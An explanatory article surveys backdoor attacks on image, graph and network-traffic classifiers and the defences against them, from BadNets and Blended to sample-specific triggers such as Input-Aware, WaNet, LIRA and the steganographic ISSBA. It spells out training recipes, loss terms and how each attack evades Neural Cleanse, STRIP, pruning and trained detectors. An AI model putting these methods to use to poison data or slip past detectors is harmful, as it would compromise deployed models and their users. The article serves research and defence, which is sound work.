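# Sample-specific backdoor attacks on neural networks and their use for traceability

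## Backdoors with one fixed trigger, and the defences built against them (2017–2019)

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The earliest attacks used the same trigger for every input. Later attackers computed a different trigger for each input, called a *sample-specific* trigger, which defeated most existing defences. Model owners have since used the technique for their own purposes, including tracing.

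"Tracing" can refer to four different tasks. A company that answers queries with its model may want to know which user sent a particular query. A company that distributes copies of its model may want to know which buyer leaked one. Someone who collected a dataset may want to know whether someone else trained a model on it. The victim of a poisoning attack may want to know who supplied the bad data. A method that works for one task rarely works for another. For example, a name hidden in a query identifies the user who sent it, but doesn't help trace a leaked copy of the model that someone runs privately.

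### How training data plant a backdoor

An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. Its input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in each colour, and its output is a probability for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability. The classifier is a neural network, which computes these probabilities through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function. A training program makes many passes through a set of labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the given labels. The developer then measures accuracy on images held out from training.

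Training does not check whether a label is true or whether the feature that predicts it is sensible. Suppose a few hundred training pictures of various digits all have a white square in one corner and the label "7". Weights that respond to the square by outputting "7" will lower the loss, and because clean pictures have no such square, these weights barely reduce accuracy on them. An attacker who adds such pictures to the training set has *poisoned* it.

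Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.9% of the marked digits received the attacker's label. They went on to American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. (They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.)

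One formula describes this attack and several others:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the clean image, p is a pattern of the same size, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. A BadNets patch has a mask of ones inside a small square and zeros elsewhere. The Blended attack, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), uses a mask with the same modest value at every pixel, so the pattern covers the whole image like a faint watermark. Both triggers are *fixed* because m and p are the same for every x.

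Chen and colleagues tested blending on a face recogniser for 1,283 people. They added 115 poisoned photographs to a training set of around 600,000, each blended with random noise at a strength of 0.2, which is hard to notice by eye. When they later blended the same noise into other faces at a strength of 0.5, the network identified 97.43% of them as the person the attacker had chosen. The figure fell to 53.74% at a strength of 0.2 and to under 2% at 0.1. The attacker could therefore use faint noise in the training data, where an inspector might look for it, but needed much stronger noise to trigger the backdoor reliably.

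Four terms recur in all of this work: target class, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate. In a made-up example, a training set holds 50,000 photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks "aeroplane" as the *target class*, adds the trigger to 500 photographs of other things and relabels them as aeroplanes. The *poisoning rate* is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. After training, the network correctly classifies 9,400 of 10,000 clean test photographs, so its *clean accuracy* is 94%. When the trigger is added to the 9,000 test photographs that do not show aeroplanes, the network classifies 8,910 of them as aeroplanes, so the *attack success rate* is 99%. The 1,000 real aeroplanes are excluded because the network would mostly label them as aeroplanes even without the trigger. The attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy indistinguishable from that of an honestly trained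 network.

### Who the attacker is

Chen and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who can add a few samples to the training data, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might, but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, an outside firm that a user hires to do all the training. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the trained model if it is accurate enough on some private test images. The firm must keep to that architecture, but it can add data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

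Some published attacks assume an attacker who controls training, and others assume one who can only alter the data. The attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) needs full control of training. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) only alter data, and they object that an attack that also has to control the loss is much less of a threat in practice. An attacker who only alters data leaves the poisoned images with the victim, whereas a dishonest trainer delivers a finished model and keeps them. Even a victim who has the poisoned images may fail to find them. Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, and for the two attack variants they checked, this removed none of the poisoned images.

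### Defences that look for the shared pattern

A fixed trigger is convenient for the attacker because the same sticker works on every stop sign, but three defences directly exploit this consistency.

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, took the formula for applying a trigger and solved it backwards. The defender has the finished model f and some clean images but does not know the mask, the pattern or the target class. For a candidate class y, a search adjusts m and p together to minimise

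ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. The term ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered images to y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, so the search prefers small triggers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ along the way so that the result still converted more than 99% of the images. The search then runs again for every other class. In a clean model it takes a large change to turn every picture into an aeroplane, and about as large a change to turn every picture into a dog. If a backdoor leads to "aeroplane", the attacker's own patch already does the job, so the smallest mask for that class should be no bigger than the patch.

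The last step is to decide whether any mask is suspiciously small. If ten classes have masks of size 16, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 (again invented), the median is 97.5. The median distance from that median is 12.5, and multiplying it by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives a unit of about 18.5. The mask of size 16 is 81.5 below the median, or 4.4 units, which is its *anomaly index*. The method flags any class whose mask is more than 2 units below the median.

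All six backdoored models in the study scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. Wang and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to repair the models. They stamped it on correctly labelled images and retrained each model for a single pass, which brought the attack success rate down to 6.7% or less. They also found that on traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, a white square larger than 14 by 14 produced a mask that no longer stood out from the rest. A more basic limit is that the search looks for one pair of m and p that works on all the clean images at once. If the attacker's trigger is a function of x, there may be no small pair to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, makes the same criticism of reverse-engineering methods in general, which it says assume a static pattern in the pixels.

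*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) moved the check to the moment when a picture arrives. The defender blends the incoming picture with, say, 100 clean pictures drawn at random and runs the network on each blend. The defender then computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities for each blend, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and averages it over all the blends. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and highest when it spreads its probability evenly. A clean photograph of a ship, blended with a cat and then with a truck, should give scattered and uncertain predictions. A triggered photograph gives the target class nearly every time, with low entropy, because the trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold, and does so by measuring their entropies, fitting a normal distribution, and choosing the value that 1% of clean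 inputs would fall below.

With that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered inputs in the main tests on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and on German traffic signs. The abstract gives an overall miss rate below 1%, but the measured rate was 1.85% for the small square on MNIST digits. STRIP also detected a Hello Kitty image laid faintly over the entire picture, but by a narrow margin, as the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.0035 and the highest of any triggered one was 0.0024.

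STRIP works only if the trigger remains effective when the picture underneath it changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling such triggers "input-agnostic", and designed STRIP to turn this strength of the attack into a weakness. Other triggers worried them less because an attacker targeting one particular input could skip the backdoor and use an *adversarial example*, a perturbation computed to make an ordinary, untampered network err. That view was reasonable in 2019, but it does not account for a network that computes a new trigger for any picture, which makes the attack as general as one with a fixed trigger.

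Gao and colleagues tested one exception to their assumption, a *source-specific* backdoor, in which a single trigger works only on pictures from chosen classes. (Papers abbreviate both this and the sample-specific kind as SSBA.) On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from the chosen classes and on fewer than 20% from the others. They concluded that STRIP, with no triggered samples to learn from, appeared to be ineffective against this backdoor.

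*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the suspicious part of a picture and tests its effect on other pictures. To find that part, it uses Grad-CAM, an existing technique that uses the network's gradients to draw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced a prediction. SentiNet computes this map for the predicted class, subtracts the maps for other classes that parts of the picture suggest, and keeps what is left as the suspect region. It pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many change to the predicted class. A large patch could cause errors just by covering things up, so SentiNet also pastes the same shape filled with random noise and records how confident the network remains. A trigger can be recognised because it changes many images to the predicted class, while the noise-filled version affects few.

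SentiNet caught 99.2% of successful attacks on one backdoored face recogniser. On the stop-sign network from BadNets it caught only 85% and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs, which Chou and colleagues attribute to coarser heatmaps in that architecture. The paper's title and threat model both state that the defence assumes a trigger that is *localized* (confined to one small region) and *universal* (reusable on other images). A pattern blended over the whole image violates the first assumption, and a sample-specific trigger violates the second, because a region that activates the backdoor in only one image will not do so when pasted onto a hundred others.

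These methods work against the triggers they were designed for. Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on two networks with a fixed white square as the trigger, stamped in one case and blended in the other, and it recovered similar patterns in the right corner. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, still rates many of the classical tools as effective on reusable patches but weak on sample-specific triggers.

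### Fine-Pruning and the idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defence that does not search for the trigger. It builds on an observation from BadNets that the traffic-sign networks had groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu et al. reasoned that a network with spare capacity stores the backdoor in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to fall. Pruning alone reduced the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, and that of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%.

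They then designed an attack that defeats their own pruning defence. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons, plants the backdoor in what remains, and puts the pruned neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. To counter this, they followed pruning with *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails on an ordinary backdoor, since neurons that stay inactive on clean images receive no updates. But it does change neurons that clean images also use, which is where the pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the speech backdoor's success rate to 2% in its ordinary form and 0% in its pruning-aware form. On traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, the rates were still 29% and 37%.

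Fine-Pruning assumes that clean inputs and the backdoor use separate neurons, and adds fine-tuning in case they don't. It is less clear whether this assumption also depends on a fixed trigger. Nguyen and Tran leave Fine-Pruning off their list of defences that need an image-independent trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that it does depend on one. They suggest that the separation probably holds because a simple repeated pattern takes only a few neurons to encode, and that a more complicated trigger might not leave the two groups so separate. This is a conjecture, and the decoy attack complicates it, because Liu and colleagues had merged the two groups of neurons in that attack using ordinary fixed triggers.

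## Triggers computed for each image by a generator trained with the classifier (2020)

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet all depend on a trigger that stays the same across images. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, March 2020) introduced the first way around them, which was to draw triggers at random. Its Random Backdoor fills a small square with random pixel values, new for each poisoned image, and pastes it at one of four permitted places. The attack succeeded on all test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). With a single target class, clean accuracy fell by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two. Because no two squares matched, the classifier must have learned something broader than a pattern, perhaps that a patch of noise in one of those places indicates the target class.

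The second method, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), replaces the random draw with a small neural network that turns a vector of random numbers into a square trigger. The attacker trains this generator together with the classifier. In each round, the attacker runs clean images through the classifier and computes the ordinary loss, then pastes newly generated squares onto images and computes a second loss, which is low when the classifier outputs the target class. Both losses update the classifier, but only the second updates the generator. The generator therefore learns to make squares that the classifier recognises easily, while the classifier learns to recognise them. A variant called c-BaN also gives the generator the target class as input, so one generator can make triggers for every class.

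BaN's triggers vary, but they do not depend on the image, because the generator never receives it. The random vector determines the pattern, and a separate random choice determines its location. Any of the squares should work on any picture. Salem and colleagues see this as an advantage because, if a defence blocks a marked image, the attacker can draw another trigger for the same picture and try again. On MNIST, however, BaN's squares looked almost identical, which the researchers attribute to the simple dataset and the lack of any loss term that rewards difference. Adding a layer that randomly switches off some of the generator's outputs made the squares differ again.

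Neural Cleanse classified all these models as clean. STRIP was harder to evade. Even when Salem and colleagues trained the c-BaN models with half-strength triggers and moved the MNIST triggers to the middle of the picture, the entropies of clean and marked inputs overlapped only for some target classes. This is to be expected, because the triggers don't depend on the picture underneath and so may still work when another picture is blended in.

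Triggers computed from the input appeared a few months later, first for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. *Graph Backdoor* (2020) uses a small graph as the trigger. Its generator has one network that encodes the features and surroundings of the nodes where the trigger will go, and two more that turn these encodings into the trigger's links and node features. The paper argues against a fixed trigger because it ignores the differences between graphs, which weakens the attack, and leaves a shared pattern for defenders to find. According to the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), the attacker trains the generator and the classifier at the same time.

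### The Input-Aware Dynamic attack

In October 2020 Nguyen and Tran did the same for images and added a further requirement, that a trigger made for one image should fail on every other. Let f be the classifier, g the generator and B(x, t) the image x after trigger t has been applied with the masking formula given earlier. They call an attack *strictly input-aware* if it meets two conditions for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ:

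- Diversity: ‖g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ > ε for some constant ε > 0, so different images get different triggers.
- Non-reusability: f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ, so an image carrying another image's trigger keeps its correct label yᵢ.

The generator's encoder shrinks the image in stages to a compact description, and its decoder expands that description into a pattern the size of the image. A mask, fixed before the joint training, determines how the pattern combines with the image.

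During training, the program takes each image x with its label y, draws a second image x′ at random, and picks one of three modes:

- Clean mode, with probability 0.8: the classifier receives x and should output y.
- Attack mode, with probability 0.1: it receives B(x, g(x)) and should output the target class c.
- Cross-trigger mode, with probability 0.1: it receives B(x, g(x′)) and should output y.

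The *classification loss* L_cla is the usual cross-entropy loss for whichever mode came up. In both attack mode and cross-trigger mode, the classifier receives a picture with a generated pattern on it, but the correct labels differ. The classifier therefore has to learn whether the pattern belongs to the picture, because detecting a pattern is not enough to tell the two modes apart.

A second term, the *diversity loss*, applies to the generator:

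L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Suppose two photographs are a distance of 20 apart. If their triggers are 2 apart, the diversity loss is 10; if the triggers are 20 apart, it is 1. Identical triggers would make it infinite. Because the numerator is the distance between the photographs, two nearly identical photographs can have nearly identical triggers without a large loss. The program minimises L_cla + λ·L_div with λ = 1 and updates both networks at every step, but the diversity term affects only the generator because it does not contain the classifier's weights.

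Nguyen and Tran warn that without the diversity loss, the generator collapses to one pattern for all images. A likely reason is that a single pattern is the easiest thing for the classifier to learn in attack mode, so early in training the generator gains most by producing one strong pattern every time. BaN's similar-looking squares on MNIST are consistent with this. Here the collapse would also make the training contradictory, because if g(x) and g(x′) are equal, attack mode and cross-trigger mode produce the same marked image but assign it different labels.

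With both terms in place, the trained networks gave these results on test images:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (German traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| Attack success rate | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
| Cross-trigger accuracy | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

Neither network was trained on the test images, so the classifier had not simply memorised which patterns go with which pictures. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that are still classified correctly when they carry another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.5 points below clean accuracy, so the triggers were mostly but not entirely exclusive to their own images.

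### How the attack fared against defences

Neural Cleanse found no suspiciously small mask in any of the three models, largely because of the cross-trigger mode. When Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 model without it, the attack worked just as well, but cross-trigger accuracy dropped to around 10% and Neural Cleanse gave the model an anomaly index of 9.43, far above the threshold of 2. Computing a trigger from each image is therefore not enough to evade this defence. The triggers must also fail on other images, or Neural Cleanse can find a single trigger that works on all of them.

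STRIP failed for a related reason. Blending another photograph into a marked image changes the picture, so the trigger no longer matches it and no longer activates the backdoor. The predictions then vary, and their entropy falls in the same range as for clean inputs.

To test Fine-Pruning as a defense, Nguyen and Tran removed idle neurons step by step and plotted clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, so a defender could not prune away the backdoor and keep a useful model. This is consistent with the conjecture by Li and colleagues that complicated triggers are not confined to a few idle neurons.

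Another defense tested against the attack was *mode connectivity*, which repairs a model by mixing it with another. The defender takes two tampered models and uses a small set of clean images to find a curve of weight settings connecting them. Models partway along the curve should keep their clean accuracy and lose the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the error rates on marked and clean images stayed close along the whole curve. The largest gap was 20 points, at the midpoint with 2,500 clean images.

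Defences have since improved, but this type of trigger is still hard to defend against. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, a defence that searches an image for suspicious regions and neutralises them. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a single ordinary trigger from 97.17% to 3.30%. With input-aware triggers the rate fell from 98.12% to 16.34%, the highest remaining rate among the attacks compared, partly because such patterns seldom match TRIM's stored trigger representations.

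When Nguyen and Tran submitted their paper to NeurIPS, one reviewer questioned whether anyone needed the attack, arguing that adversarial examples already differ from image to image and that an attacker can compute them without touching the training. The reviewer also called the triggers "very visible" in the sample images, and still doubted the method's practical value after Nguyen and Tran replied. The objection was fair. Gao and colleagues had made a similar point about adversarial examples in 2019, and an attack that requires control of the training should offer some advantage over adversarial examples. A trained generator does have one practical advantage, because it produces a trigger for a new image in a single pass, whereas adversarial examples often take repeated gradient calculations for each input. The triggers' visibility was a weakness, and two attacks published in 2021 addressed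 it.

### Invisible changes: WaNet and LIRA

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) switched from adding patterns to bending the image. Their trigger is a *warping field*, which gives a small displacement for each pixel. The program fills each pixel of the new image by reading the old image at a slightly shifted position. They build the field by drawing random displacements for a 4-by-4 grid of points, scaling them to be small, interpolating smoothly between them, and clipping any that would reach outside the image.

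WaNet's trigger falls between fixed and sample-specific. The attacker warps every image with the same field M, so anyone who has the field can mark any picture without a generator. But the warp shifts edges and leaves flat areas unchanged, so the pixel-by-pixel difference between the clean and warped images varies from picture to picture.

In a first version, the networks learned to react to pixel-level traces of the warping procedure instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse found small scattered patterns that set off the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran corrected this with a *noise mode*. With probability 0.1, the program warps a training image with M and gives it the target label. With probability 0.2, it warps the image with M plus random noise and keeps the correct label. As with cross-trigger mode, the classifier learns to ignore inputs that only resemble triggered ones. On CIFAR-10,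 clean accuracy was 94.15%, attack success 99.55%, and accuracy on images with a randomly disturbed warp 93.55%. The models then passed Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Pruning also failed against them, which complicates the interpretation of the Fine-Pruning result above, because it shows that a backdoor can survive pruning even when every image carries the same warp.

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could detect the warp. Forty participants, who had been told how each attack worked, tried to tell 25 traffic-sign images from their 25 marked copies. They were wrong 28% of the time for WaNet and at most 7.7% of the time for four older attacks; random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Some recognized WaNet's copies by noticing that a round sign was not quite round. When Nguyen and Tran displayed marked images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still triggered the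 backdoor.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, went back to a learned generator and put a strict limit on what it may change:

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

The second expression means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, which Doan and colleagues set at 0.005. They train the classifier to minimise an equally weighted sum of its losses on clean and marked images, and the generator to minimise only the loss on marked images. Training the two together is unstable because the loss on marked images can drop to almost zero so quickly that the classifier stops improving on clean ones. They therefore train the classifier for a full pass through the data against one version of the generator before swapping in an updated one. After 50 passes, they freeze the generator and train only the classifier.

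LIRA reached a success rate of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and its clean accuracy was about the same as that of untampered models. In a human test modelled on WaNet's, participants were wrong 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The models also passed Neural Cleanse. The explanation for how LIRA evades STRIP is that the blend of two triggers, g(x₁) + g(x₂), need not equal g(x₁ + x₂), the trigger the blended picture would require. LIRA has no cross-trigger mode or diversity loss, so nothing in its training directly requires a trigger to fail on other images.

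Salem and colleagues had already trained the trigger function and the classifier together, as had the Input-Aware attack, although Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as the first attack to learn both. LIRA added a trigger too faint to see. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021), by Doan, Lao and Li, who had all worked on LIRA, soon sought to extend this concealment from the pixels to the network's internal representations, where many defences look for traces of a backdoor.

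### Network traffic

*TrojanFlow* applies joint training to classifiers that identify the application behind encrypted internet traffic. Such a classifier may take the sizes of 256 successive packets as input. An attacker can't change these sizes freely, since shrinking a packet would lose data and networks limit how large a packet can be. The generator takes the packet sizes from the current stretch of traffic and the one before it, and outputs a whole number of bytes to add to each packet. The sender adds this padding, and the recipient, who is part of the scheme, removes it.

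The generator's loss penalises large triggers, and the resulting triggers added at most one byte to each packet, an overhead of 0.02%. On traffic from ten applications, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against one classifier architecture and 99.8% against another. A fixed wave pattern, adapted from an attack on images, added 40.6% to the traffic and succeeded at most 62.1% of the time. Five detectors, including Neural Cleanse, missed the backdoor. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because both fixed triggers tested came from image attacks and nobody had optimised them for traffic, but the tiny overhead is impressive on its own.

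### The need to control training

In the Input-Aware attack, WaNet, LIRA and TrojanFlow, the attacker trains the classifier and hands it to the victim. WaNet needs this control least, because its warping field is fixed before training starts. The learned generators need it because each is updated using gradients passed through the classifier, which must also be trained on the generator's latest triggers. Control of training also lets the attacker build a known defence into the loss. Salem and colleagues did this with MNTD, which trains classifiers to recognise backdoored models. At first, 49 of 50 such classifiers detected the c-BaN model. After Salem and colleagues trained it against a similar classifier, only one of the 50 did.

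BaN can work without control over the victim's training, at least on an easy dataset. Salem and colleagues trained the generator with a CIFAR-10 classifier, converted its coloured squares to grey and used them to poison MNIST. The attack had a 100% success rate on a model trained normally on the poisoned digits. However, these squares do not have to match the image, so the victim's classifier has much less to learn than it would with triggers that do.

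Triggers that work only on the image they were made for are harder to plant when the attacker doesn't control the model's original training. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attacker who acts only when someone compresses a finished model by rounding its weights. Even with extra labelled data to train a generator, input-dependent triggers succeeded only 14.48% of the time when they also had to leave images carrying another image's trigger unaffected. The paper attributes this to having little data at that stage and no well-trained generator.

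By May 2026 an attacker could train an image-dependent generator without access to the victim's training. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, train it against a clean classifier of the attacker's own and then only poison the data. In place of feedback from the victim's model, they predict what an ideal classifier would learn from the poisoned dataset. If ρ is the poisoning rate, p(x) and q(x) are the densities of clean and marked images at x, and μ(x) is the probability of the target class on clean data, that classifier assigns x to the target class with probability

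[(1 − ρ)·p(x)·μ(x) + ρ·q(x)] / [(1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x)]

With a poisoning rate of 5%, in a region where clean images never belong to the target class, the formula gives that class a probability of 5% if marked images are as dense as clean ones, and 84% if they are a hundred times as dense. The generator therefore learns to move each image, by a small, bounded change, to a region where clean images are rare. Before any defence, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet.

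## Hidden messages as triggers, planted through training data alone (2021)

An attacker who only alters data gets no feedback from the victim's classifier, so the generator must learn from another task. Li and colleagues chose *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message in something ordinary so that nobody suspects it is there. They trained a network to hide text in photographs, used it to hide the same short string in a tenth of a training set, and changed the labels of those images to the target class. A standard classifier trained normally on this data acquired the backdoor. Li and colleagues presented the attack, often called ISSBA, at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021.

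### Hiding text with a pair of networks

An image file stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits. Changing the last bit shifts the brightness by one level, which is too little to see. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes a backdoor whose trigger is text hidden in these bits, such as the word "Apple" repeated many times. The attacker turns each character into eight bits and writes them into the last bits of the brightness values, moving on to the second-last bits if the text is too long to fit. Longer texts are easier for the classifier to learn but make the changes to the image easier to see.

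Text stored like this is fragile, because saving the picture as a JPEG scrambles the last bits. *HiDDeN* (2018) replaced the hand-written rule with networks that are trained together. An encoder alters a picture to hide a string of bits in it, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the altered picture. During training, the altered picture can be blurred, cropped or compressed before it reaches the decoder, so the encoder has to learn to hide the bits in a way that survives these changes. A third network learns to tell altered pictures from originals, and the encoder also learns to make them harder to tell apart.

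ISSBA uses the networks from *StegaStamp* (2019), a system that hides web links in printed photographs for a camera to read. The encoder is a *U-Net*, which shrinks the picture in stages to a coarse summary and then expands it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. The encoder outputs a *residual*, an image-sized array of positive and negative numbers that the program adds to the photograph. The decoder starts with a *spatial transformer*, which estimates and undoes any rotation, shift or skew before the remaining layers read the bits. During training, StegaStamp simulates the distortions that printers and cameras cause. In tests with 100-bit messages, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits on average.

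Li and colleagues kept StegaStamp's four loss terms and gave them these weights:

L = 2.0·L_R + 1.5·L_P + 0.5·L_C + 1.5·L_M

- L_R is the squared size of the residual.
- L_P, the perceptual loss, compares the internal responses of an image-recognition network to the original and the altered picture. It follows human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does.
- L_C comes from a *critic*, a network that learns to tell altered pictures from originals. It is high when the critic can spot the alteration.
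- L_M is the cross-entropy between the true bits and the decoder's predictions. If a bit is 1, a prediction of 50% costs 0.69 and a prediction of 99% costs 0.01.

The encoder could minimize the first three loss terms by returning the photograph unchanged, so the fourth is needed to make it embed the string. Without the first three, it could write the string visibly across the picture. Training on all four produces a residual that the decoder can read and that people mostly overlook. Training ran for 140,000 steps of 16 images each, which took 7 hours 35 minutes on photographs of objects and 3 hours 40 minutes on faces. Marking an image afterwards took 0.2 seconds.

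### From the string to the poisoned dataset

The attacker first picks a string to represent the target class, such as the class's name, its number or even a random character. In Li and colleagues' example, the target is "goldfish". The attacker puts the string and a photograph of a bullfrog through the encoder, gets back an image that looks the same, and labels it "goldfish". The attacker does this to a chosen share of the training set, mixes the marked images with the untouched ones and passes on the dataset. The decoder is used only earlier, during the encoder's training, to make sure that the residual carries the string.

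The victim does everything else, and the attacker neither knows nor influences the architecture, the loss or the training schedule. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs any picture through the encoder with the same string and submits the result to the trained model. The attacker therefore needs access to the digital picture before the classifier receives it. A sticker like the one on the BadNets stop sign will not work, because the residual depends on the whole picture.

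Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two different images contain different triggers. In symbols, T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) whenever xᵢ ≠ xⱼ, where G(x) is the marked image and T(G(x)) is the trigger in it. This condition is weaker than Nguyen and Tran's, which also required a trigger to fail on every other image. ISSBA has no equivalent of Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger mode to enforce that failure, and on faces a trigger made for one picture usually works on another.

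### What the classifier learns when every residual differs

A classifier can learn a trigger that differs from picture to picture. The older method of hiding text in the last bits of pixel values shows how this is possible. Suppose the text requires a certain pixel's last bit to be 1. A brightness of 200 then becomes 201, while 201 stays as it is. If the text requires a 0, 201 becomes 200 and 200 stays. The change can be +1, −1 or nothing, depending on the picture, but the last bit always matches the text, so a program can read it without knowing what changed.

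A learned encoder has a more complicated rule, but the same thing can happen. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) averaged many images that carried a hidden mark and subtracted the average of the originals to get the average residual. For RoSteALS, a method that adds nearly the same pattern to every picture, the average residual showed a grid. Subtracting this grid from marked pictures cut the share of correctly decoded bits to 24%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For HiDDeN, the average residual shrank to zero as the number of images grew, and the decoder still decoded more than 95% of the bits correctly after the subtraction. HiDDeN's residuals therefore have no common pattern that averaging can find, but a network can still decode them. Yang and colleagues put StegaStamp in the same category as HiDDeN, though they did not test it.

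ISSBA's classifier has an easier task than a decoder, since it only needs to learn whether the mark is present, and the false labels in the training set supply the answer. There is good evidence that an ordinary classifier can learn to read the message too. Saberi, Asnani and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptable Watermarking*, added a small set of weights to a ResNet-50, a common image classifier already trained on ImageNet photographs. After they trained these weights, the network could read messages from three hiding methods with at least 99% of the bits correct. On the two methods with the faintest marks, it did no better than guessing. Saberi and colleagues suspect that such weak signals are too hard for a network to learn without earlier training on hidden messages.

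ISSBA's classifier may not learn a mapping from the string to the target label, as Li and colleagues describe. Every poisoned image carries both the string and whatever traces the encoder leaves regardless of the string, and clean images carry neither. A classifier could therefore fit the training set perfectly by detecting that the encoder had altered an image, without distinguishing one string from another. This shortcut is realistic because ordinary classifiers can learn to recognise a particular encoder's output. Saberi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to identify which of several methods had marked an image and used its prediction to choose the decoder. On undistorted images, this recovered 96.9% of the messages in full, against 97.2% when the method was known in advance. Marking test images with a different string would settle the question, but Li and colleagues report no such test.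 The backdoor works for an attacker either way, but the difference would matter to a model owner who wanted to use different strings to identify different users.

Someone who discovered ISSBA's string would probably still need the attacker's own encoder, or a close copy of it, to activate the backdoor. Saberi and colleagues trained the same hiding method twice, changing only the random starting weights, and neither decoder could read the other encoder's messages.

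### Results on objects and faces

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes from ImageNet, with 500 training images per class, and on the 100 people with the most photographs in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. They poisoned 10% of the training images and compared ISSBA with two attacks that use fixed triggers, BadNets and Blended. Both put a 20-pixel-wide white square with a cross-line in the bottom right corner of the image. The square was opaque in BadNets and blended in at 10% strength in Blended.

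| Training data | Clean accuracy, objects | ASR, objects | Clean accuracy, faces | ASR, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

ISSBA therefore works about as well as an opaque square and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Its success rate stayed above 99% for three other target classes. With VGG-16, an older type of network, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of objects and 100% of faces.

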